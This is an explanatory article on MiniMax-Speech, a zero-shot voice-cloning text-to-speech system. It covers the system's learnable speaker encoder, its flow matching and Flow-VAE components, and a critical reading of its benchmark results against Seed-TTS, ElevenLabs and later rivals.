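# MiniMax-Speech: zero-shot voice cloning with a learnable speaker encoder

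## What is MiniMax-Speech, and how did voice cloning work before it?

MiniMax-Speech is a text-to-speech (TTS) system, software that turns written text into spoken audio. Given a short recording of a person, it can also clone their voice and use it to read new text aloud in any of 32 languages. The Shanghai company MiniMax built it and sells it as Speech-02-HD. The main public account of how it works is the May 2025 technical report *MiniMax-Speech* (below, "the report"), by Bowen Zhang, Congchao Guo and eighteen colleagues. When the report appeared, the system ranked first on a public leaderboard based on listeners' votes between pairs of audio clips.

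To clone a voice, many comparable systems of the time needed a recording and its transcript. MiniMax-Speech can work from the recording alone, and most of the interesting parts of its design follow from that.

Former researchers from SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, founded MiniMax in December 2021, and it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Besides speech models, it makes large language models, a video generator called Hailuo, and Talkie, an app for chatting with artificial characters. In October 2025, MiniMax (2025) named the voice-agent platform Vapi and the maker of Rokid smart glasses among the firms that build on its speech models.

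### Names and versions

"MiniMax-Speech" is the research name for Speech-02-HD, which MiniMax also calls "MiniMax Speech 02" in a summary of the report. MiniMax began selling it alongside Speech-02-Turbo on 2 April 2025. MiniMax's launch page, *Speech-02-series* (2025), recommends HD for voiceovers and audiobooks and Turbo for live conversation, where delay matters more. The page calls them "two specialized models" but does not explain how they differ internally, so findings about HD may not apply to Turbo.

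T2A-01-HD ("T2A" stands for text-to-audio) is from the generation before MiniMax-Speech. MiniMax announced it on 15 January 2025, according to TestingCatalog, a site that tracks AI product launches. MiniMax's page for the model uses "T2A-01-HD" and "Speech-01-hd" interchangeably, so readers can usually assume that "Speech-01" elsewhere refers to this model.

| Model | Release | Languages | What MiniMax advertised |
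|---|---|---|---|
| T2A-01-HD (Speech-01-HD) | 15 January 2025 | 17 | Cloning from 10 seconds of audio; automatic choice of emotion |
| Speech-02-HD | 2 April 2025 | 32 | Steadier rhythm, closer clones |
| Speech 2.5 | 6 August 2025 | over 40 | Better copying of accent, style and age |
| Speech 2.6 | 29 October 2025 | over 40 | Delay under 250 milliseconds; fluent speech from halting or accented recordings |
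| Speech 2.8 | 23 January 2026 | over 40 | Written tags for laughs, breaths and throat-clearing |

The dates from Speech-02 onwards come from MiniMax's own release list, *Models*. The announcements of Speech 2.5 and 2.6 are each dated one day later than the list. In the 2.5 announcement, MiniMax (2025) also puts the release of Speech-02 in May, and seems to have confused it with the month of the report. Speech 2.8 was still the newest speech model in late November 2026, when the latest entry on the list was an image model dated 10 November.

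The announcements of these successors give few engineering details. For 2.8, MiniMax (2026) mentions an "optimized" extraction of voice features but doesn't explain it. The report therefore documents Speech-02-HD, and we can only guess how much of that design remains in the model MiniMax now sells.

### What MiniMax released and what it kept

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, examine how it works and retrain it. A customer with paid access can only send text and recordings and receive audio.

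MiniMax appears to have published no weights for its speech models. In April 2026, the official MiniMax-Speech collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, contained the report, a running demo and a test set. The company's release list labels several other models as open, but no speech models. MiniMax offers a speech connector on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it only links other software to the company's online service.

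The test set is the part that outsiders can reuse. To build *TTS-Multilingual-Test-Set*, MiniMax took recordings of one man and one woman in each of 24 languages from Mozilla Common Voice, a public archive of donated speech, and added 100 sentences per language. Researchers can clone each language's two voices with any system, generate the sentences and score the result. The licence allows reuse with credit, provided that adapted versions are shared on the same terms. The model speaks 32 languages, so the test set leaves out at least eight of them.

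Everything else comes through the paid service or a reseller. Cloudflare, for instance, priced *MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD* at $1 per 10,000 characters in May 2026. MiniMax also offers to install the Speech-02 models in a customer's private cloud, so copies may run outside the company's own servers.

MiniMax has not released the weights of MiniMax-Speech, although it has released those of several other models. Its M1 language model, with 456 billion parameters, can be downloaded from Hugging Face, and MiniMax describes M3, the language model it launched in June 2026, as open-weight too. The company's *New Releases* include an open-source video model, H3, and an open-weight image model built on it. Among these open models, the closest relative of MiniMax-Speech is Music 3.0, a music generator from July 2026. MiniMax says that its Flow-VAE, the component that produces the final sound wave, "inherits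 the MiniMax Speech architecture", but the company retrained it for music.

This limits how well anyone can check the report. Researchers can buy audio from the service and measure it, but they can't replace one part of the model, retrain it and see whether the voice gets worse. They would need experiments like that to show which parts of the design matter.

### Voices as numbers

Timbre is the sound quality that lets a listener tell two people's voices apart even when both people read the same sentence at the same pitch and speed.

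A synthesiser needs this quality in numerical form. A speaker encoder is a neural network that converts reference audio (a recording of the target speaker) of any length into a fixed-size list of numbers, the speaker embedding. A good encoder produces nearly the same list when a woman reads a weather report as when she orders lunch, but a different list when her brother orders lunch.

Engineers can also represent speech as a sequence of audio tokens, which are codes from a finite set that each stand for a short stretch of sound. At 25 tokens per second, a four-second sentence becomes 100 tokens. Representing speech this way lets them reuse the technology behind chatbots, the autoregressive Transformer. This network produces a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and it works on audio tokens much as it works on pieces of words.

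Two scores recur in this field. Word error rate (WER) measures whether the words come out right. Evaluators run the generated audio through a speech recogniser, compare its output with the intended text and compute

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the text. If the text is "please call me tomorrow morning" and the recogniser returns "please call me tomorrow", one word in five is missing and the WER is 20%. Lower is better. The recogniser makes mistakes of its own, and these count too, so even a recording of a human being may not score zero.

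Speaker similarity (SIM) measures whether the voice is right. Evaluators put the reference audio and the generated audio through a network built for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They then take the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a and b:

SIM = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in almost the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. A higher score means the voices are more alike, as measured by the verification network.

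A system that mumbles in the right voice gets a high SIM but a poor WER, and one that speaks clearly in the wrong voice gets the reverse. Neither score measures whether the speech sounds natural, so developers also care about listeners' votes. MiniMax advertised "99% vocal similarity" when it launched Speech-02, but didn't say what measure it used. The figure has no obvious connection to either score and shouldn't be read as a SIM of 0.99.

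### Three earlier routes to a cloned voice

Traditionally, making a computer speak like a particular person meant collecting a lot of that person's speech and training a model on it. Researchers later found several ways to clone a voice from a short recording without new training. These methods differ in how they give the model information about the voice.

One earlier approach to voice cloning reused a speaker encoder from speaker verification. Engineers train the encoder to tell large numbers of people apart, freeze it, and feed its embeddings to the synthesiser as an extra input. During training, the synthesiser receives each sentence with an embedding of its speaker, and so learns which regions of the embedding space correspond to which kinds of voice. Given a stranger's embedding, it should then produce a voice close to theirs. This method needs no transcript of the reference audio.

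The weakness of this approach is that the encoder was trained for speaker verification, which works best when the encoder ignores whatever varies between two recordings of one person, such as mood or pace. A synthesiser could use some of this information, but because the encoder is frozen, training the synthesiser cannot recover it. MiniMax-Speech instead trains the encoder together with the synthesiser.

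Another approach does without the embedding and treats cloning as continuation. Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, is the best-known example. The software converts a recording of the target speaker, which can be as short as three seconds, into audio tokens. The model then receives the recording's transcript, the new text and the audio tokens, and continues the token sequence. Because the most plausible continuation is in the same voice, the new text comes out in the target speaker's voice. Alibaba's CosyVoice 2, from December 2024, also works from a transcribed recording.

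This kind of prompting copies the speaker's pace, mood and pausing as well as their timbre, which helps if the user wants all of that. But an angry recording tends to produce an angry reading, whatever the new text is about. The method also needs a transcript of the recording, from a person or a speech recogniser, and an error in it gives the model a false example of how text and sound correspond. A recording in one language is less suitable as a prompt for text in another.

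The third approach keeps the speaker encoder but trains it together with the synthesiser. The user still supplies only audio. James Betker took this approach in Tortoise, described in a 2023 paper, and later that year the company Coqui released XTTS, a multilingual system that builds on Tortoise. When the synthesiser predicts the wrong sound, training adjusts both the synthesiser and the encoder to reduce the error. The embedding therefore comes to contain whatever about a speaker helps to predict that speaker's speech, rather than features chosen in advance.

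MiniMax-Speech builds directly on this line of work, and Zhang and colleagues credit Betker. In their abstract they still call the learnable speaker encoder "a key innovation", which seems generous for an idea that had been in print for two years. Anything new must be in how MiniMax built the encoder into a larger system and in how well the result works.

### "Zero-shot" and "one-shot"

This history also made the field's terminology confusing. The VALL-E and CosyVoice 2 papers both use "zero-shot" to mean that the model was not trained on the target speaker. The user's recording is its first exposure to that voice.

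Zhang and colleagues call that same method one-shot. They use "shot" as it is used for language models, to mean a worked example in the prompt. If a user shows a chatbot one English sentence with its French translation and then asks for another translation, that is one-shot. The task in TTS is to turn text into speech, so a recording with its transcript is one worked example. A recording without a transcript shows what the speaker sounds like but gives no example of text becoming speech, so cloning from it is zero-shot.

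Both usages are coherent, since the older one counts training on the speaker and the report's counts examples in the prompt. But the report's usage happens to suit MiniMax, because its own system gets the more impressive label and competing systems are called "one-shot". The difference can make comparisons misleading, because a result that CosyVoice 2's developers call "zero-shot" may need to be compared with a "one-shot" result for MiniMax-Speech. From here on, both terms have the report's meaning: zero-shot cloning uses reference audio alone, and one-shot cloning adds one recording paired with its transcript.

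MiniMax-Speech can do either zero-shot or one-shot cloning, and the results differ audibly. MiniMax (2025) compares the two on a demo page, with its own comments. When the source recording is a furious monologue in Chinese, the zero-shot version keeps the speaker's identity but sounds somewhat calmer, while the one-shot version sounds angry in every sentence. When the source is a high-pitched voice in the style of Japanese animation, the one-shot version reproduces the exaggerated pitch better, and the zero-shot version's pauses follow the new text. The company chose and described these samples itself, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how reliable it is. Still, one would expect this pattern, because a transcribed recording gives the model a specific delivery to continue, while an embedding leaves the delivery more open.

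## How does it make new speech from a short recording of a voice?

In *MiniMax-Speech*, Zhang and colleagues describe a two-stage system for making new speech from a short recording of a voice. Suppose a user uploads eight seconds of a woman talking about her garden and wants her voice to read a ten-second train announcement. A Transformer first turns the text of the announcement into a coarse sequence of audio tokens, and a flow matching model then uses those tokens to generate the detailed sound.

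The text also goes in as tokens. A standard method called byte pair encoding splits it into common fragments, so "departure" might become "depart" and "ure". The speaker encoder condenses the garden recording into a single vector. The Transformer uses this vector and the text tokens to produce audio tokens one at a time. Each second of speech takes 25 audio tokens, so the announcement takes 250. In one-shot mode, the Transformer continues from the tokens of a transcribed example.

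MiniMax trained a separate network, called a tokenizer, to convert audio into tokens. It was trained on mel-spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has in each frequency band over time. The tokenizer replaces each 40-millisecond stretch with a code from a fixed list. MiniMax also trained it with a speech-recognition objective to help the codes preserve the words.

A list of 250 codes can't hold all the detail in ten seconds of sound, so the flow matching model supplies the rest. It takes a speaker embedding and the Transformer's output, stretched to a finer time scale, and generates a sequence of continuous features called latents. A decoder network turns the latents into a sound wave.

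### Why the encoder must hear a different clip

MiniMax trains the speaker encoder jointly with the Transformer, so the encoder's embedding suits speech synthesis. Joint training also covers all 32 languages, whereas an encoder pretrained for speaker verification may have been trained on fewer.

But joint training creates a risk. If the encoder received the same recording that the Transformer was learning to predict, it would learn to store the words in the embedding, and the Transformer would learn to take them from there instead of from the text. The system would then perform badly for customers, whose reference audio contains different words from the text. Zhang and colleagues call this "semantic leakage" and avoid it by using different audio for the reference and the target, though they give no figures for how much it harms performance. Betker (2023), in *Better speech synthesis through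 scaling*, had already trained Tortoise's encoder on "another clip of the same person speaking".

Using a different clip keeps the target's words out of the embedding, but the embedding can still include anything the two clips share. If both come from one podcast, they probably have the same microphone, room and mood. Zhang and colleagues write that the encoder captures "pure vocal identity", but elsewhere that it captures timbre and prosodic style. The second description seems more accurate, because on MiniMax's own demo page the zero-shot clone of a furious speaker sounds only somewhat calmer than the original.

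Alibaba's developers dealt with leakage differently. In *CosyVoice 2*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed the speaker embedding from the language model that predicts the tokens and kept it only in the flow matching stage. They had found that it carried information about language and manner of speaking as well as identity. The error rate fell from 2.96% to 2.56% in Chinese and from 4.57% to 3.81% in English, with little change in similarity. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026), a review of the CosyVoice models, also links the removal to better content prediction. However, that embedding came from a fixed verification network, so the result is weak evidence about an encoder trained with the Transformer.

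In one-shot mode, words from the reference transcript can also leak into the new speech. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) on Qwen3-TTS, which also offers cloning with or without a transcript. They replaced one word of the reference transcript with a wrong one and left the audio unchanged. The share of clips that ran suspiciously long, a sign of repeated or invented words, rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. The wrong word was audible in 7% of clips, nearly always near the start.

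### Does the learned encoder clone better?

Zhang and colleagues tested the encoder by training three models on a large subset of their Chinese data. One used the learned encoder, one used a fixed speaker-verification encoder called CAM++, and one had no speaker embedding and relied on an example recording with its transcript.

| Source of the voice | Mode | WER (%) | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | Zero-shot | 1.252 | 0.730 |
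| Learned encoder | One-shot | 1.243 | 0.746 |
| Fixed verification encoder | Zero-shot | 1.400 | 0.746 |
| Fixed verification encoder | One-shot | 1.704 | 0.744 |
| Transcribed example only | One-shot | 1.207 | 0.726 |

In zero-shot mode, the learned encoder has an error rate about a tenth lower than the fixed encoder's, or roughly one and a half fewer errors per thousand words, but its similarity score is also lower. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim in the introduction that their experiments "compellingly" show an advantage in both similarity and intelligibility. Only the one-shot results support that claim, and the learned encoder's lead in similarity there is 0.002. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

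The comparison with the last row is probably the best evidence for the design. With the learned encoder and no transcript, the speech is nearly as clear as that from a model that needs a transcript, and the similarity score is about the same.

The similarity scores may also be misleading. The network that computes SIM is a verification network built on a speech model called WavLM. A synthesiser that works from verification features may reproduce what such networks compare, and so score well without sounding more like the original speaker to a listener.

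Several experiments make this plausible. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that embeddings from seven verification networks, including a WavLM-based one, captured pitch range and timbre but little about rhythm. An encoder that helps to copy someone's rhythm therefore gains almost nothing in similarity score. Du and colleagues found that the choice of network can reverse a ranking. On a Chinese test, a WavLM-based network scored MaskGCT above CosyVoice 2, by 0.774 to 0.748, while another network scored CosyVoice 2 higher, by 0.806 to 0.752. Scores in *CLEAR* (2025) also varied with the network used to measure them.

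Better verification networks don't seem to solve this. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained such networks in 35 configurations and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike two different people sound. A network's verification error rate had almost no correlation (0.07) with how well its scores matched the listeners' ratings.

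*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of a high score from a separately trained verification encoder. The system scored 79.8 out of 100 for similarity when it used the embedding and 69.5 when it worked directly from the reference audio. Genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. Since the clones made with the embedding scored higher than genuine recordings, they must be matching something besides the speaker's identity.

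*An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations* (Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek, 2025) directly tested the simplest form of the bias, in which a network gives higher scores to clones made from its own embeddings, and did not find it. The study put three fixed encoders in turn into one Czech system. Two of them were also used as measuring networks, but neither scored its own clones clearly above those made with the original encoder, and 23 listeners rated the original encoder's clones highest. All three were verification encoders, though, so verification networks may still give higher scores to clones made with such encoders than to clones made with learned ones.

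For these reasons, the fixed encoder's lead of 0.016 is weak evidence that it clones voices better, but they don't support the claim in the introduction either. A listening test on the same models could have shown which encoder clones better, but Zhang and colleagues report none.

### From noise to latents

Flow matching is a way to generate data by moving gradually from random noise to a realistic sample. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, set out the standard method. Let x₁ be the latents of a real recording and x₀ random noise of the same size. A straight line connects them:

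x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, with t running from 0 to 1

The velocity along this line is always x₁ − x₀. A network u learns to predict it from the current point, the time t and the available conditions. Leaving out a very small constant, the loss is

L = E ‖ u(x_t, t, c, s, p) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

In MiniMax-Speech, c is the Transformer's stretched output, s is the speaker embedding, and p is the latents of an example recording, if one is provided. E is the average over recordings, noise and times. If the noise is −1 and the real value is 3, the point a quarter of the way from the noise to the real value is 0, and the correct velocity there is 4.

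To generate speech, the software starts from fresh noise, with no real recording to aim for, and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. Lines from many training pairs pass near any given point, so the network learns their average velocity. Nobody can compute that average directly, but Lipman and colleagues proved that training on individual pairs gives the same gradients as training on the average would. The average direction changes along the way, so one big step isn't enough, and CosyVoice 2 takes ten smaller ones.

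Zhang and colleagues do not give their loss function or the number of steps they use. Their idea of combining a speaker embedding with an example comes from CosyVoice 2, whose loss uses the absolute difference instead of the squared one, and MiniMax may have used either. During training, MiniMax sometimes supplies the beginning of the target sentence as the example and sometimes omits it, so that the finished model can work with or without an example.

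### Flow-VAE

In many systems, the flow matching model generates a mel-spectrogram, which another network converts to sound. This process loses some of the voice. When Du and colleagues resynthesised real Chinese recordings with such a network, SIM fell from 0.755 to 0.720. MiniMax instead jointly trains an encoder, which compresses sound waves into latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into sound waves.

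This pair is a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each stretch of sound x, the encoder outputs a normal distribution q(z|x) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system draws the latent z from it. Training penalises errors in the restored sound. It also penalises the distance between this distribution and a fixed "prior", usually the standard normal N(0, 1), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This second penalty makes latents easier for the flow matching model to predict, but it also tends to make the encoder keep less detail.

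Flow-VAE loosens the penalty. An invertible network f, called a normalising flow, maps z to a new value z̃ = f(z), and training compares the distribution of z̃ with the standard normal. When f squeezes values together, their probability density rises in proportion. The change-of-variables rule expresses this as

q̃(z̃|x) = q(z|x) / |det ∂f/∂z|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches space around z. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

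KL = E[ log q̃(z̃|x) − log N(z̃; 0, I) ]

= E[ log q(z|x) − log( N(f(z); 0, I) · |det ∂f/∂z| ) ]

The expression inside the last logarithm is a probability density over z, which we can call p_f(z). The penalty is the KL divergence between q(z|x) and p_f(z), so Flow-VAE is a VAE with a learned prior instead of a fixed one.

Zhang and colleagues apply f to z̃ in their formula but to z in their text. The formula is right if f there means the inverse map. They also write that the flow gives "a more expressive posterior", which is misleading because the flow makes the prior more flexible, while the z that the decoder receives still follows an ordinary normal distribution.

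A one-dimensional example shows the effect. For a single latent, the penalty against N(0, 1) is

KL = (μ² + σ² − 1)/2 − ln σ

With μ = 3 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 4.82 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The map f(z) = z/4 changes the mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.125, which reduces the penalty to 1.87. Comparing the original latent with a wider prior, N(0, 4²), also gives 1.87.

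The map f(z) = (z − 3)/0.5 would remove the penalty for this latent entirely. But the same map has to work for every sound, and the average penalty can't fall below the amount of information the latents carry about the recordings. A learned prior can only remove the extra penalty that comes from forcing the overall distribution of latents into the wrong shape.

An earlier system, VITS, used a closely similar idea, which Kim, Kong and Son (2021) describe in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech*. VITS also puts a normalising flow in the prior, but the normal distribution behind it depends on the text. Its flow preserves volume, so the determinant is always 1 and the flow cannot represent a map such as z/4. The text-dependent distribution sets the scale instead. VITS needs its flow to generate speech, whereas MiniMax-Speech does not use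 its normalising flow after training because the flow matching model generates z directly.

Zhang and colleagues compared Flow-VAE with a plain VAE in the full system, on part of the public Seed-TTS test set:

| Test | WER, VAE | WER, Flow-VAE | SIM, VAE | SIM, Flow-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, zero-shot | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| English, zero-shot | 1.717 | 1.639 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
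| Chinese, one-shot | 0.873 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.782 |
| English, one-shot | 2.242 | 2.231 | 0.707 | 0.709 |

Flow-VAE raises SIM in every row, by at most 0.006. WER improves slightly in three rows and gets worse in one-shot Chinese. The researchers also say Flow-VAE sounded much more stable to them, but they don't report a listening test.

They also compressed and restored real recordings. Similarity to the original rose from 0.98 to 0.986, and a standard estimate of sound quality (wideband PESQ) rose from 4.20 to 4.30. They claim "significant advantages" on every measure, but the intelligibility score was 0.993 for both versions.

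The plain VAE left little room for improvement. Its restored recordings scored 0.748 for similarity to a separate clip of the speaker, compared with 0.750 for Flow-VAE's. Together with the loss that Du and colleagues measured, this small difference suggests that dropping the mel-spectrogram mattered more than adding the flow. But the two teams used different test samples, and MiniMax published no mel-spectrogram version of its own system for comparison.

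### Three extensions

Because the main model receives the voice as a vector, MiniMax can add features without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues describe three such extensions but report no measurements for any.

MiniMax-Speech controls emotion with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million numbers, but a LoRA correction built from two matrices, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, has only 16,000. MiniMax trains one LoRA module per emotion, and the software loads the one the user selects.

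Each training example consists of reference audio, a text and a recording of that text in the desired emotion. When the reference already had that emotion, the model copied it from the reference, and the emotion module gave little control. Neutral references produced the most expressive speech, while references with random emotions gave natural results and a stable voice. MiniMax also collected recordings of the same sentences in several emotions, so that the module wouldn't learn to associate an emotion with particular words.

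Another extension creates a voice from a description such as "a warm, middle-aged female voice", with no reference audio. The researchers compressed voice representations from the Transformer and the flow matching model to 128 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. A small model then learned to predict these numbers from written descriptions and tags for gender, language, pitch, speed and volume. During training, the researchers randomly hid key words in the descriptions so that the model would also work with incomplete ones.

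Professional voice cloning is for customers who have more recordings of the speaker. MiniMax freezes the Transformer and trains only the speaker embedding, a vector that it adjusts until the model predicts the speaker's recordings better. This vector then replaces the encoder's output. Each new customer adds just one vector to store, so MiniMax can serve thousands of customers with the same model. Zhang and colleagues say the method helps most with strong accents and distinctive voices. It presumably can't add a sound that the frozen model can't make.

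### What the report leaves out

Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of parameters, the number of audio codes, the length of the speaker embedding or the computing power they used. They also don't describe the internal design of the speaker encoder, their main innovation. They mention in a footnote that Speech-02-Turbo has a different architecture, chosen for speed and cost, but don't describe it.

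It's also unclear whether the flow matching model receives the audio tokens themselves or the Transformer's richer internal activations. The choice could matter a lot, since Betker found that switching to activations improved the second stage of Tortoise more than any other design decision.

MiniMax describes its training data in one paragraph and doesn't say how many hours of recordings it used or where they came from. Outsiders therefore can't tell whose voices the model learned from, or how much of its quality comes from the data rather than the design. MiniMax did report that it checked transcripts with two speech recognisers, used the timing of speech to correct punctuation, kept steady background noise, and used a verification model to make sure each file contained a consistent voice. Other developers disclose more. Betker listed 896 hours from two public datasets and 49,000 hours of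 audiobooks and podcasts he had scraped from the internet, and Clark and colleagues report 6.1 million hours from public and private collections.

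## How good are its clones, and what did the top arena rank show?

Zhang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art word error rate and speaker similarity. Their main evidence is a test that the Chinese company ByteDance released in 2024 alongside its speech system, Seed-TTS. The test has about 1,000 English items from Mozilla Common Voice and 2,000 Chinese items from DiDiSpeech. Each item pairs a short transcribed recording with a new sentence for the clone to read. The speaker also recorded the new sentence, so evaluators can score a real voice on the same task.

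| Voice | English WER (%) | English SIM | Chinese WER (%) | Chinese SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14 | 0.730 | 1.25 | 0.755 |
| MiniMax-Speech, zero-shot | 1.65 | 0.692 | 0.83 | 0.783 |
| MiniMax-Speech, one-shot | 1.90 | 0.738 | 0.99 | 0.799 |
| Seed-TTS, one-shot | 2.25 | 0.762 | 1.12 | 0.796 |

The Chinese scores for real recordings come from *OmniVoice* (2026), in which Zhu and colleagues present a rival model.

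In English, the zero-shot clones had about five fewer errors per thousand words than recordings of the real speakers, but they resembled the reference audio less. Adding a transcript raised similarity to 0.738, just above the real recordings, but also added two or three errors per thousand words. Seed-TTS scored higher on similarity, at 0.762, so the claim that MiniMax-Speech leads on both measures is wrong for English. It is correct for Chinese, though the lead in similarity is only 0.003.

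Newer papers cite different results for MiniMax. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) lists its English error rate as 1.65%, the zero-shot figure, while Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) lists 1.90%, the one-shot figure. Open models have since passed both results. In Alibaba's table, dots.tts has an English error rate of 1.30% and a speaker similarity of 0.771, and LongCat-AudioDiT has 1.50% and 0.786.

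### How a clone can score better than a real person

A cloned voice can score as clearer than the original because a speech recogniser does the scoring, and it makes more mistakes on some kinds of speech than on others. Common Voice volunteers record themselves at home, with varying accents, microphones and background noise, and some of them speak unclearly. A synthesiser learns from many speakers and tends towards typical pronunciation, which recognisers handle best. The speech-recognition objective in MiniMax's tokenizer may strengthen this tendency.

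Zhu and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale. Across 102 languages, their clones had an average character error rate of 4.00%, against 5.11% for real recordings. They conclude only that their model has exceeded what current recognisers can measure, not that it speaks better than people do. So at error rates of one or two percent, a small lead may reflect the recogniser's biases more than any difference a listener would notice. A lower error rate may even come with worse speech, since Alibaba's researchers report in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* that pushing error rates lower consistently made their model's speech less natural and expressive.

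Clones can score higher on similarity than real recordings of the same speaker because they imitate one particular recording. A person's second recording may differ from the first in mood, pace or distance from the microphone, but a clone copies much of this from the first, along with the voice. Human listeners respond to this too. When Zhu and colleagues asked people to rate likeness to the reference audio from 0 to 5, real recordings of the same speaker got 3.02 and OmniVoice's clones got 3.80. So MiniMax-Speech's SIM of 0.738, against 0.730 for real recordings, reflects closeness to the reference recording and doesn't mean that its clones capture the speaker's voice better than a real recording does.

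### Twenty-four languages

For other languages, Zhang and colleagues used MiniMax's own 24-language test set to compare MiniMax-Speech with Multilingual v2, a model the American company ElevenLabs released in August 2023.

MiniMax-Speech had the higher similarity score in all 24 languages, with leads ranging from 0.03 in Arabic to 0.37 in Vietnamese. Its average was 0.766, against 0.655. Each language had only two speakers, so one bad recording could distort the result for that language, but it could hardly account for MiniMax-Speech's lead in all 24.

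The error rates are less one-sided. ElevenLabs had the lower rate in 13 languages, including German, Polish, Russian and Turkish, but MiniMax-Speech had a far lower average. This is mostly because ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 had error rates of 73.9% in Thai and 73.4% in Vietnamese, where the recogniser could transcribe very little correctly.

ElevenLabs had not offered either language. At the model's launch, ElevenLabs listed 28 supported languages, and Thai, Vietnamese and Cantonese were not among them. (Neither was Russian, in which the model did well, so the list isn't a perfect guide to what it could read.) Leaving languages out changes the averages a good deal:

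| Languages included | MiniMax-Speech, average WER (%) | Multilingual v2, average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 3.77 | 10.95 |
| Without Thai, Vietnamese and Cantonese | 2.52 | 3.04 |
| Also without Chinese and Japanese | 2.48 | 1.96 |

ElevenLabs supported Chinese and Japanese, so its high error rates in those languages (16.0% and 10.6%) are real failures. A customer who needed Asian languages had a good reason to choose MiniMax. In the other 19 languages, ElevenLabs was usually a little clearer, but MiniMax was always closer to the speaker's voice.

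The Cantonese figures are unreliable for every system. MiniMax-Speech scored 34.1%, but the problem seems to be mostly Whisper, the recogniser used for that language. Zhu and colleagues scored their own Cantonese clones at 17.7% with Whisper and 2.3% with another recogniser. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) also attributes the high Cantonese rates to the recogniser.

### Speaking a language the speaker didn't record

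Zhang and colleagues also tested cross-lingual cloning, in which the clone speaks a language other than the one in the reference audio. Zero-shot clones were clearer, but one-shot clones sounded more like the speaker.

This is to be expected from the design, since some of the sounds and rhythm of the transcribed example probably carry over into the new language. The higher similarity of one-shot clones may therefore come partly from a foreign accent, which could raise the verification network's similarity score. Someone dubbing a film into Spanish would probably prefer the clearer version, unless they wanted to keep the speaker's accent.

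Cross-lingual cloning remained a weak point for a later MiniMax model, Speech 2.8 HD. Alibaba's researchers tested it through MiniMax's paid service on 12 pairings of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, they report that it made more errors than Alibaba's own model in all 12 pairings, and more than ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 in nine. Its highest error rate was 30.7%, for Chinese voices reading Japanese, compared with 10.7% for Eleven v3 and 6.5% for Alibaba's model. Japanese writing uses many Chinese characters, so the model may read some of them as Chinese when it clones a Chinese voice, though the researchers didn't test this.

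### How later models did on MiniMax's test

MiniMax published its test set, which made it easy for competitors to compare their models with MiniMax's, and many did. Alibaba tested on ten of its 24 languages for the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and again for the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Liao and colleagues tested on all 24 for the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), as did Zhu and colleagues for OmniVoice.

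| Model | Date | Languages tested | Lower error rate than MiniMax-Speech | Higher SIM than MiniMax-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | 10 | at least 6 | 10 |
| Fish Audio S2 | March 2026 | 24 | at least 11 | at least 17 |
| OmniVoice | April 2026 | 24 | 14 | 24 |

Within a year, other models had surpassed MiniMax-Speech in similarity on its own test. OmniVoice is perhaps the most striking case, because it has only 0.8 billion parameters and Zhu and colleagues trained it entirely on open datasets, totaling 581,000 hours. Its average similarity is 0.830, compared with 0.839 for dots.tts, from June 2026.

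OmniVoice's lead in clarity is less impressive. Its average error rate is 2.85%, against 3.77% for MiniMax-Speech, but most of that gap comes from Cantonese. Without Cantonese, the averages are 2.20% and 2.45%. Liao and colleagues also concede that MiniMax and ElevenLabs still do better in some languages with little training data.

These comparisons share some weaknesses. The papers on Qwen3-Omni and OmniVoice give identical figures for MiniMax-Speech, to the third decimal, which suggests that both teams copied them from MiniMax's report instead of generating new audio. Each team scored its own model, and small differences in how software strips punctuation or writes out numbers can shift an error rate. The test sentences are also public, so developers can check their models against them before deciding which version to release.

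The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (October 2026) uses a more careful method. Fish Audio ran three competitors, including the new Eleven v4, on the test set through their paid services and scored them the same way as its own model. It copied results for three others and noted that they had been scored differently. MiniMax's model is no longer among the competitors, although the test still carries the MiniMax name.

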